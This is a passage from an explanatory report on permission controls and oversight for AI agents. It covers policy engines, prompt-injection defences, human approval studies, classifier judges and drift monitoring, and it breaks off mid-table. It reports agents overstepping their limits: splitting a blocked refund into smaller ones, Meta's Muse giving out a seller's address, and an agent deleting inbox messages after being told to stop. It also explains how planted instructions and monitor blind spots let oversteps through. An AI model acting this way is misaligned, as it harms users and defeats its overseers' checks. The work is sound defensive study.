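They report that the agent's success on its legitimate tasks stayed close to its level without the defense on both benchmarks. When they tried other models as the agent on AgentDojo, task success without an attack stayed the same or fell slightly. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks without Progent, and adding Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

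Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read anything an attacker could have altered. With that policy fixed for the whole run, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to read.

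*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write, and that planted text may cause an update to loosen the limits. The second objection applies to a deployment that approves every expansion, as the main tests did. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the updates and found that these raised the success rate only marginally. The first objection is harder to answer because the solver can prove that an update hasn't widened a policy, but not that the original policy was right.

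All of these tests involved planted instructions. Agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a tedious procedure, and Progent's results don't show how often it would stop them. Progent should help because it blocks a forbidden call whatever the agent's reason, but the model that writes the policy may treat an agent's shortcut as reasonable and allow it.

### AgentSpec, Cedar and Open Policy Agent

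*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob waits for confirmation. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a substitute action, or have the model examine its own decision.

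AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies, whereas Progent blocks any action that no rule allows. If the shop forgets to write a rule about vouchers, the support agent can't issue any under Progent, and the shop will soon hear about the problem. Under AgentSpec, the agent can issue them freely, and the shop may never notice that the rule is missing.

The researchers' own rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code from running and added a delay of milliseconds. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. For robots, about 96% of the actions o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented illegal driving in five of eight scenarios. Such gaps in the rules are more dangerous in a language that allows any action no rule covers.

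Companies that already use a general policy language may not need a new one. Amazon's Cedar describes each request by its principal, action, resource and context, which correspond closely to *p*, *a*, *o* and *v*. Its policies permit or forbid requests, and it denies any request that no policy permits. Wu and colleagues note that Cedar's formal design lets software analyse policies, for example to check whether two are equivalent. Open Policy Agent, whose language is Rego, accepts any structured data and returns a structured answer, so companies use it for purposes ranging from controlling access to web services to checking changes in their infrastructure.

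Both decide each request independently of earlier ones, which is the design Tallam argues against. He would still keep them for the part of a decision that concerns a single request, and add a layer that handles the session. This seems sensible, since the shop's rule about whose orders the agent may read doesn't depend on earlier requests.

### Limits that depend on earlier actions

Suppose a customer asks for a $120 refund on order 1182. The support agent proposes it, and a rule limiting each refund to $50 blocks it. Progent's standard error message includes the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. Even without an attack, an agent that follows this instruction may well propose three refunds of $40, each within the limit.

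Later that day, after the shop has paid $470 in refunds, the agent proposes a $45 refund on another order. This also passes, although it would bring the day's total to $515.

The decision point can catch both if it keeps running totals. Let *x* be the proposed refund, *r* the amount already refunded on the order, and *R* the amount refunded that day. The refund is within the grant only if

*r* + *x* ≤ 50 and *R* + *x* ≤ 500.

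| Proposed refund | Already refunded on the order | Already refunded that day | Rule on the amount alone | Rule with totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40, order 1182 | $0 | $200 | Allow | Allow |
| $40, order 1182 | $40 | $240 | Allow | Ask the supervisor |
| $40, order 1182 | $40 | $240 | Allow | Ask the supervisor |
| $45, order 1207 | $0 | $470 | Allow | Refuse |

Cedar and Open Policy Agent can apply these conditions too, if the gateway looks up *r* and *R* and includes them in the request. In Progent, the policy-writing model could instead respond to a $40 refund by lowering the limit for that order to $10, and the solver would accept the change automatically because it only removes permissions. This relies on the model to propose the change and subtract correctly, so a sum from the payment records is safer.

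A total limits only the actions it counts. If the customer has three orders, the agent can refund $40 on each without breaking either limit, so a shop that wants to prevent this needs a third total for each customer. Tallam also describes a support agent that avoids the approval threshold for refunds by issuing a series of small credits or changing what the customer's account includes. As with external email, he would base approval on the action's effect, requiring it for any action that disburses value. Applied literally, this rule would require the supervisor to approve even a $5 refund. A single total for refunds, credits and account changes would catch these workarounds without sending every small refund for approval, but someone would have to assign a dollar value to the account changes.

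### Rules about sequences

Other limits depend on the order of events rather than on amounts. For example, the supervisor's ban on combining staff notes with mail could be a rule that the support agent must not message a customer after reading the staff notes on that customer.

Software usually enforces such a rule with a finite-state machine. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each event either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. This rule needs only two states.

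| Current state | The agent asks to read the notes | The agent asks to message the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Notes unread | Allow, and change to "notes read" | Allow |
| Notes read | Allow | Refuse |

The machine stores only its current state, however long the session lasts, so the decision point doesn't have to search the history at every step. It does not replace a running total, because a few states can record that the agent has paid a refund but not the total amount refunded.

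*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework by researchers at Barclays, compiles each of its sequence rules into a machine of this kind. A rule can specify which events count, their required order, and how much time may pass between them. Patterns usually have fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them. The framework keeps separate machines for each agent and discards them when the session ends. If the support agent read the notes and passed them to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's machine would still be in the "notes unread" state, so the shop would need a rule that also covers messages between agents.

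### A transfer rule that may act too late

MI9's main example of a timed rule requires a manager's approval for bank transfers. The rule's state machine starts idle. When it detects that the agent has called the transfer tool, it moves to "pending approval" and waits up to 60 seconds for approval from someone with the manager role. If none arrives, the machine may report a violation, which goes straight to the framework's escalation component.

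As described, this rule detects a violation but doesn't prevent one. The clock starts when the agent calls the tool, and nothing in the rule holds the transfer while the machine waits. If the bank carries out the transfer in two seconds, the report comes 58 seconds after the money has gone. Another of the framework's examples also lets the action happen first, because it requires approval after a write to a database, not before.

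Wang, Singhal and colleagues intend the framework as a whole to do more than this. They describe containment measures that intervene in actions in real time, and their authorization component includes the condition that approval must come before use. A deployer could therefore connect the transfer rule to an enforcement point that holds the call, releases it on approval and refuses it after 60 seconds. The rule would then prevent unapproved transfers, but it would also refuse a legitimate one whenever the manager is away from her desk for more than a minute. Anyone buying such a system should ask whether it holds the transfer during those 60 seconds or lets it go through.

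The framework is also designed to miss some violations rather than raise false alarms. The researchers argue that halting legitimate work by mistake often does more harm than letting an occasional violation of a timing rule go undetected. Records of events can reach the machine late or in the wrong order, so it waits briefly to sort them. It processes any later record as soon as it arrives, which the researchers say may cause it to miss a violation but never to report one falsely. It's hard to see how that could hold for the transfer rule. If the manager approves in time but the record of her approval is badly delayed, the machine can't distinguish her approval from a missing one.

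Whether the preference is sound depends on the action. Let *q* be the probability that a suspicious action is a violation, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of stopping a legitimate action. Stopping the action is cheaper on average when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*c*, which is the same as

*q* > *c* / (*L* + *c*).

Suppose that wrongly stopping a $45 refund costs a shop $5 in staff time, and wrongly stopping a $10,000 transfer costs a bank $100. The shop should stop the refund when the probability of a violation exceeds 10%, but the bank should stop the transfer when it exceeds about 1%. These costs are invented, but they illustrate why the same threshold can't suit every action. Tolerating missed violations is reasonable for edits someone can undo the same afternoon. For a transfer nobody can reverse, the machine should treat a missing or late approval as a refusal.

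### Rules about where data came from

The rule about staff notes also blocks harmless messages. Once the agent has read the notes, it can't write to the customer, even if the notes record only that she prefers email to phone calls. A more exact rule would block a message only if its text drew on the notes, but the decision point would then have to track where each part of the message came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, one model plans the work from the user's trusted request and never reads outside material, while a second model reads that material but can't call tools. In CaMeL, the first model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and records the source of every value in it. Before each tool call, it checks whether values from those sources may go into that call.

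For a refund, the program might read the customer's ticket, find the order, refund the original card and send a reply. If the ticket says "please pay the refund to my other card" and gives a card number, the second model can extract the number but can't add a step to the program. If a faulty program passed that number to the payment tool, the interpreter would trace it to the ticket, and a rule that card numbers must come from the order records would block the payment. The same rule would block a number planted by an attacker, even if the attack went undetected.

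An agent defended by CaMeL finishes fewer tasks. Tallam gives its completion rate on AgentDojo as 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, or about one-twelfth fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this reduction as comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure on the same benchmark than simpler defences such as filtering the list of tools.

The average probably combines very different results for different tasks. A request to pay a bill of a stated amount fits CaMeL well, because the planning model can write the whole program in advance. Alice's email is much harder to handle because the steps of the task are in the email, which the planning model must not read. Progent can handle this request by expanding its policy when the email arrives, but somebody then has to decide whether the new steps are what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues also point out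 that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent, whereas a developer can add Progent between an existing agent and its tools.

### Six answers besides allow and deny

When the agent proposes a $45 refund after the shop has paid $470 that day, denying it is a poor response if the customer is owed the money. Tallam's five-plane architecture therefore adds six other responses, which he calls interruption primitives.

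| Answer | What it does | The $45 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the action until a question is settled | The gateway holds the refund while it checks whether an earlier $40 payment failed and should come off the total |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to someone with more authority | The supervisor decides whether to exceed the daily cap |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with less authority | The agent may refund at most $30 for the rest of the day, so it can't pay the $45 |
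| Modify | Changes the action before it takes effect | The gateway changes $45 to $30 and pays that |
| Defer | Lets the action proceed once a condition holds, up to a deadline | The refund waits until the daily total resets |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier point and reverses what has happened since | If the refund has already gone out, the shop tries to cancel it |

Escalation fits this case best, because the supervisor has the authority to pay the refund and can establish that the customer is owed it. A pause makes sense only if the total is in doubt. Deferral would also get the customer her $45, but the support agent's grant expires after eight hours. The agent would need a new grant the next morning, and the decision point should then check the refund again.

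Modification may be the worst choice here. It keeps the shop within its cap by paying a customer $30 when she is owed $45, which nobody asked for. In Tallam's safer example, the control plane replaces a sensitive identifier in an agent's tool call with a stand-in code, and the work continues as before. A control plane can reasonably change how an action handles data, but it should not choose a new amount or recipient on the principal's behalf.

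Narrowing is more useful earlier in a session. As soon as the support agent reads the staff notes, the control plane can remove its permission to send messages. The later message then fails an ordinary permission check, so the decision point doesn't need a separate rule about the sequence.

Rolling back takes the most preparation. Each action needs a matching action that undoes it, and the harness has to save the agent's state before anything takes effect. Tallam proposes policies that classify actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and that require explicit authorization for the irreversible ones. A refund is at best partly reversible. The processor may be able to cancel the payment on the same day, but the customer may already have read the message promising the refund.

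Tallam argues from the structure of an agent's run that these answers cover every decision a control plane needs to make, but he does not claim to prove it. Pause and defer overlap so much that a shop could treat them as one. Open Policy Agent can return a structured answer, such as "escalate" with a supervisor's name, so Tallam overstates when he says that existing policy engines can return only yes or no. It is harder to build the software that holds the refund, notifies the supervisor and resumes the run when she replies.

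### How long a decision takes

Tallam measured a prototype of the decision engine on a policy of 32 clauses, with 20,000 repetitions for each of five lengths of delegation chain. The average decision time for each length ranged from 4.9 to 15.4 microseconds, and 99% of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. An agent's action typically takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, mostly because of the model and the tools, so even the slowest average would add less than 0.02%. Longer chains did not consistently take longer. A chain of one averaged 11.0 microseconds and a chain of four averaged 4.9, which suggests that much of the variation was noise.

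These figures cover only the core of the policy engine. The prototype simulates the agent and the four enforcement planes, and the test doesn't include a network request to fetch the day's refund total, which would probably take many times longer than the ruling. Systems that use a model to maintain their rules take longer still. After each tool call, Progent calls a language model to check whether the policy might need to change and, if so, calls it again to write a new one, so each action can require two extra model calls. Evaluating the rules takes little time, so a deployer should look for delays in gathering the facts and writing the rules.

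### An action within every limit

Some unwanted actions satisfy every rule described so far, as the $50 refund for a $12 overcharge did. Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle arrived with a broken lid, and that she doesn't want her money back because she needs a working kettle by Saturday. The support agent refunds the full price of $38 and closes the ticket. The order is hers, the amount is below $50, the day's total is well below $500, and the money went to the original card, but the shop would much rather have posted her a new lid.

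The systems' designers acknowledge this limit. Tallam says his architecture doesn't improve an agent that keeps proposing poor but authorised actions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as planted text that steers an AI travel agent from the best hotel to another legitimate one. They removed two such tasks from AgentDojo before testing, so the 1.0% success rate doesn't include them.

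The shop could add a rule that forbids a refund when the customer has asked for a replacement. That would prevent a repeat of the kettle case, but it wouldn't cover a customer who wants an apology or a discount on her next order. Even this rule needs more than the order number, the amount and the payment history, because the customer's wish appears only in the text of her complaint. Someone or something has to read the complaint and judge what she meant.

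## Asking a person or a second model when rules do not decide

The shop's supervisor would probably have stopped the kettle refund if she had read the complaint, but she can't read every complaint the support agent handles. The control plane has to select which actions to hold for her, and it can send the rest to a second model for review.

### Which actions to send to a person

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, calls for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. An agent also has good reason to ask when an action would be costly or public.

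| Reason to ask | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | A refund to a card the customer did not pay with |
| Costly | A $300 refund |
| Public | A reply to a customer's review on the shop's website |
| Near the edge of the grant | A refund for a customer who asked for a replacement |

The shop can write rules for the first three, but the fourth depends on what the customer wrote. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines checkpoints that developers specify in advance with reviews that the coordinating software starts during a run, for example when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual. These reviews would still miss the kettle refund, because $38 is not an unusual amount.

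An agent can sometimes avoid needing to ask by choosing a reversible action. Emily's agent could move her old promotions to a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days, and she could check the bin when she has time.

When the shop wants approval for an action, the enforcement point has to hold that action until the answer arrives. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

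### What the request should show

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a pattern that several agent platforms have arrived at separately. The agent pauses before a consequential action, a person receives structured information about it, and the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. For an $80 refund, the supervisor might see this:

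| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $80 to the original card, order 1190 |
| Why it needs approval | Above the $50 limit |
| Records | Customer paid $80; no earlier refund on this order |
| Customer's request | "The lamp arrived cracked. Can you send another?" |
| Can it be undone? | Possibly, on the same day |
| If nobody answers by 15:00 | No refund; the ticket goes to Dana |

The control plane should fill in these items from the proposed call, the shop's records and the original complaint. A summary written by the agent could repeat the misunderstanding that led to the action. It could also hide an attack. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to target human reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

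Showing the supervisor everything the agent has done would not solve the problem. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors when the display listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. An approver has to judge the action as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, and remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current interfaces are not designed to help approvers do this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping actions by goal and highlighting changes in the terms of the delegation. In the request above, the change to highlight is that the customer asked for another lamp and the agent proposes a refund.

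The supervisor also needs options besides yes and no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or return control to a person who can change its details or add context. The supervisor could then send a new lamp instead of a refund. The decision point should check the changed action too, because she may mistype an order number.

### When nobody answers

Microsoft lets the owner of a computer-use agent choose who receives the agent's requests for confirmation or information. That person may be in a meeting or on holiday, so each request needs a backup person, a deadline and a default outcome if nobody answers in time.

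For a payment, the default should be refusal. The agent can work on other tickets while it waits, so a slow answer delays only one customer. If the supervisor approves the refund two hours later, the decision point has to check the refund again, because Dana may have already paid it by hand. Very short deadlines are a poor way to get faster answers, since *Agent-Native Applications* warns that frequent or hurried requests make reviews worse.

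For reversible actions, Yan suggests the opposite default, in which the action goes ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels it. That would suit moving Emily's promotions to the bin but would be reckless for a refund.

### Three permission systems on one simulated day

A well-designed request still relies on the person to refuse an overstep. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of email and calendar work, a trip to the airport and leftover evening tasks. The day's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond them. These oversteps included reading recent bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

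One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. Another 44 saw only ten actions, including all seven oversteps. Claude Sonnet 5 had judged every action before the study, referring these ten to participants and allowing the other eight. The remaining 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

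| System | Oversteps let through | Requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 96 of 238 (40%) | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review first | 142 of 308 (46%) | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 148 of 245 (60%) | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The user-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of oversteps they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving every action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time compared with approving every action, because participants had to set them up. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups.

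Participants left most decisions until the agent tried to act, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under "ask", they received requests to approve 199 oversteps and approved 133. Another 15 oversteps ran automatically under "allow", and "never" blocked 31. Both actions that read private information were oversteps, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any required work, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category.

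People with "never" rules didn't receive the requests those rules covered, so the people who answered them were a more permissive group. That may explain part of the high approval rate at this stage (67%), but it can't explain the 60% in the table, which counts every overstep for every participant. Yan's data don't establish why these participants approved so often.

In the model-review group, the model referred every overstep to a person, so a person had approved all 142 that went through. Across the three groups, people approved 371 of the 745 oversteps they were asked about, or about half.

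Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm the flight, 98 of the 109 people who received the request agreed. A principal who approves an extra action has normally extended the agent's authority to cover it, and confirming a flight seems harmless. Approving the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet is harder to defend, but 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action did so. None of them had anything real at stake, and they might have been more careful with their own files.

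Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited 19 people for the user-rules group alone, but the result was similar without them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three systems, so a company can't judge an approval system by asking its users whether they feel in control.

The study fixed the categories in advance, but software in a real product would also have to work out which tools spend, send, delete or read private data. When Yan tested a model on this job, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

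### "Allow Always"

A standing "allow" rule settles future decisions, but it can cover more than its user intended. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Within a day, it had accepted an offer for a keyboard and given the buyer his home address, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). When the buyer arrived that night, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb knew nothing about the visit. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* reports that the keyboard was listed for $15 and that the buyer left after 23 minutes and gave Robb a negative rating.

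Robb first said he had never approved the deal. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that after he went through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had offered him one-time or standing permission to message buyers, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". The message template contained the pickup address he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

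On Marketplace, an agent answers "is it still available?", accepts a price or discloses an address by sending a message. Permission to send messages therefore covers all three, but Robb meant to allow only some of them. Meta could have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard freely and made it ask for approval each time it was about to agree to a sale or give out an address.

When Robb asked for an explanation, Muse attributed its behaviour to a mistaken combination of two permissions, one for the pickup address and one for automatic answers. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though the two permissions did combine in that way. Robb then told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test whether it had. His instruction had not changed what the system let Muse do, and Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα* reports that Muse gave the address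 to five more people.

Other users grant standing permissions just as readily. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025) describes a study in which about 95% of participants let a simulated assistant share some data automatically at least once. About 90% shared data the task didn't need in at least some scenarios. When the assistant asked for data that plainly did not belong, the proportion who chose "share always" fell from about 83% to 74%. Robb had no such warning sign before the buyer reached his building.

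A narrower standing permission would keep much of the convenience. Yan suggests that after a person repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient alone, while still requiring approval for messages to anyone new.

### How many requests a threshold produces

People grant standing permissions partly because they are tired of being asked. When they have to approve one action after another, they pay less attention to each, which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests.

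An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful than usual.

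A shop can estimate its review workload before it sets a threshold. Suppose a large retailer's agents propose 1,000 refunds a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each request. The comparison of thresholds below uses an invented but plausible spread of refund amounts.

| Ask about | Requests a day | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| Refunds above $20 | 500 | 17 hours |
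| Refunds above $50 | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Refunds above $100 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Refunds above $200 | 10 | 20 minutes |

With a $50 threshold, one reviewer would be busy for almost the whole working day. With a $20 threshold, she would have about 50 seconds for each request if she did nothing else for seven hours.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that too many requests can make a system less safe. The retailer's figures suggest when this might happen. Suppose the retailer lowers its threshold from $100 to $20, which raises the number of requests from 50 to 500 a day, and the share of mistakes the reviewer catches falls from 17% to 5%, as it did over the testers' sessions. If mistakes are equally common among small and large refunds, she catches more of them in total, because 500 × 5% is larger than 50 × 17%,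 but most of those she catches are small. She now catches only 5% of the mistakes above $100, down from 17%, and those are the ones on which the retailer can lose the most money.

The paper also argues that a control plane should limit escalations because an attacker could flood the reviewer with them. The retailer would then have to hold or refuse the excess, since approving it without review would let the attacker bypass the reviewer.

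### Approving a plan instead

A person can also approve a plan once, before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person followed the agent's work.

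Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they became visible. No strategy scored best on all the participants' ratings. Whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment, and having a stop button didn't ensure that they would recognise it. The study is small for a comparison of four strategies, so its finding about plans is promising but needs to be replicated.

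Claude Code's users also seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. They reject 39% of plans and only 3% of requests. A plan offers more to object to, and many of the rejections may concern quality rather than safety, but people who reject two plans in five are unlikely to be approving the rest by reflex.

Imperfect supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, which created new opportunities for error.

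Plan approval would suit Emily's mailbox, where she could approve a list of senders and a cut-off date. The control plane would then prompt her again only if the agent proposed something outside that list.

### A second model as the judge

A model can review every action without getting tired. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses one in place of most permission requests, and the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. For example, the model might review an agent's proposal to delete branches on a server that colleagues also use, after a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of a program).

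Auto mode first identifies actions that need no judgment. Read-only tools can run at once, and so can edits inside the project, which version control can undo. The deletion belongs to neither group, so it goes to a classifier, a language model instructed to judge actions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.

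The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes the results of tool calls because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, and the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. Here the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the shared ones are hard to restore, so the classifier blocks the deletion. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask.

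When a main agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, its instructions look like a user's messages to the sub-agent's classifier, so every task appears authorised. The classifier therefore also reviews each task when the main agent hands it over, and the sub-agent's actions when the sub-agent finishes.

Anthropic published these error rates for the system.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Oversteps missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
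|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick decision and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the wrongful blocks but lets more oversteps through. The 17% rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only oversteps that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

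In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite shared history. Attempts to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions did more harm than good. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

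### Later figures for auto mode

By August 2026, Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The resulting 11% miss rate does not show an improvement on the earlier 17%, because the commands in this experiment were plainly dangerous, while in the 52 real cases, whether an action was an overstep often depended on what the user had meant.

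Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and may choose differently for risky work. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

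In a separate evaluation of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result provides little evidence of how well the classifier blocks attacks, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off.

Results are much worse when the user's authority is deliberately unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. The scenarios were built to be hard, so neither this figure nor the benchmark averages show the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

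### Mistakes a person and a model may share

If people and models made unrelated mistakes, a shop could use both and expect each to catch much of what the other missed. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The totals imply that both blocked 137 commands and both missed 110. The testers therefore caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%), so the commands that got past the model were harder for people to recognise too.

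Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A careful expert might add more, but a tired person clicking through the same requests would add almost nothing.

A vague request is likely to mislead both a person and a second model. The classifier's misses typically came from treating a related instruction as consent, and people may do the same when an action looks helpful, such as adding $12 travel insurance to a trip. In Yan's study, about half of the people who saw that request approved it. Both also depend on the same records, so if the order database has the wrong price, neither the supervisor nor a second model will catch a refund based on it.

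A supervisor may remember that a customer telephoned yesterday, or that a batch of kettles came with faulty lids. A model acting as judge can read a long complaint at the end of the day as closely as it read the first one. But if the agent and the judge are built on the same model, they may misread a complaint in the same way, so a shop that tests several judges should check whether they catch the errors its own agent makes.

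To catch the kettle refund, the shop would have to depart from Anthropic's design by giving the judge the customer's complaint. The customer is not the principal, and her complaint reaches the agent as a tool result, which auto mode's classifier never receives. The judge needs the complaint to compare the lid she wanted with the refund, but the complaint could also contain text planted by an attacker. The shop can limit that risk by letting the judge only refuse a refund or send it to the supervisor. Planted text might then cause the judge to pass a bad refund, but the $50 and $500 limits would still apply.

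## Restricting a running agent step by step

By 11:00 one morning, the support agent has closed ten tickets and paid refunds on seven, totaling $310. It normally refunds about one ticket in five. All seven customers wrote that their parcel never arrived. Every refund was within the limits, so the decision point allowed it, and $190 of the daily cap remains.

The shop doesn't yet know whether a courier has lost a van full of parcels, several people are telling the same lie, or the complaints contain planted instructions. Graduated containment is designed for this kind of doubt. When a signal arrives, its severity is assessed and the control plane restricts the agent accordingly. Someone then reviews the case and either restores the agent's authority or restricts it further.

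### The signal

In MI9, the governance framework that Wang and colleagues developed at Barclays, signals come from authorization checks, sequence rules and drift detection. Drift detection compares an agent's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour under the same goal. For counts of events, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* is the recent share of events of type *i*, *qᵢ* is the usual share and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, the divergence is

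*D* = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*).

The score is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the support agent issues refunds on 70% of tickets instead of 20%, the score is 0.19. Whether that is alarming depends on how much the score varies from one morning to the next, so MI9 bases its thresholds on past variation.

If tickets were independent, seven or more refunds in ten would occur less than once in a thousand mornings. But a lost van would make them far from independent, so the signal is good evidence that something has changed, though it doesn't identify the cause. MI9 therefore treats drift as a risk factor, not a violation.

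Monitoring each agent separately can miss a pattern spread over many of them. If ten copies of the support agent each paid one extra refund, none would stand out. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander, therefore proposes also monitoring the whole population of agents and treating repeated near misses, such as a series of $49 refunds under a $50 limit, as a signal.

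### Scoring the agent

MI9 decides how closely to govern an agent with its Agency-Risk Index. An assessor scores the agent from 0 to 3 on four criteria in each of three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability and continuity. With *s* as the score on criterion *c* in dimension *d*, the index is

ARI = ⅓ Σ_d ( 1/12 Σ_c *s*_{d,c} ).

The support agent's scores might look like this:

| Dimension | Scores | Total out of 12 |
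|---|---|---|
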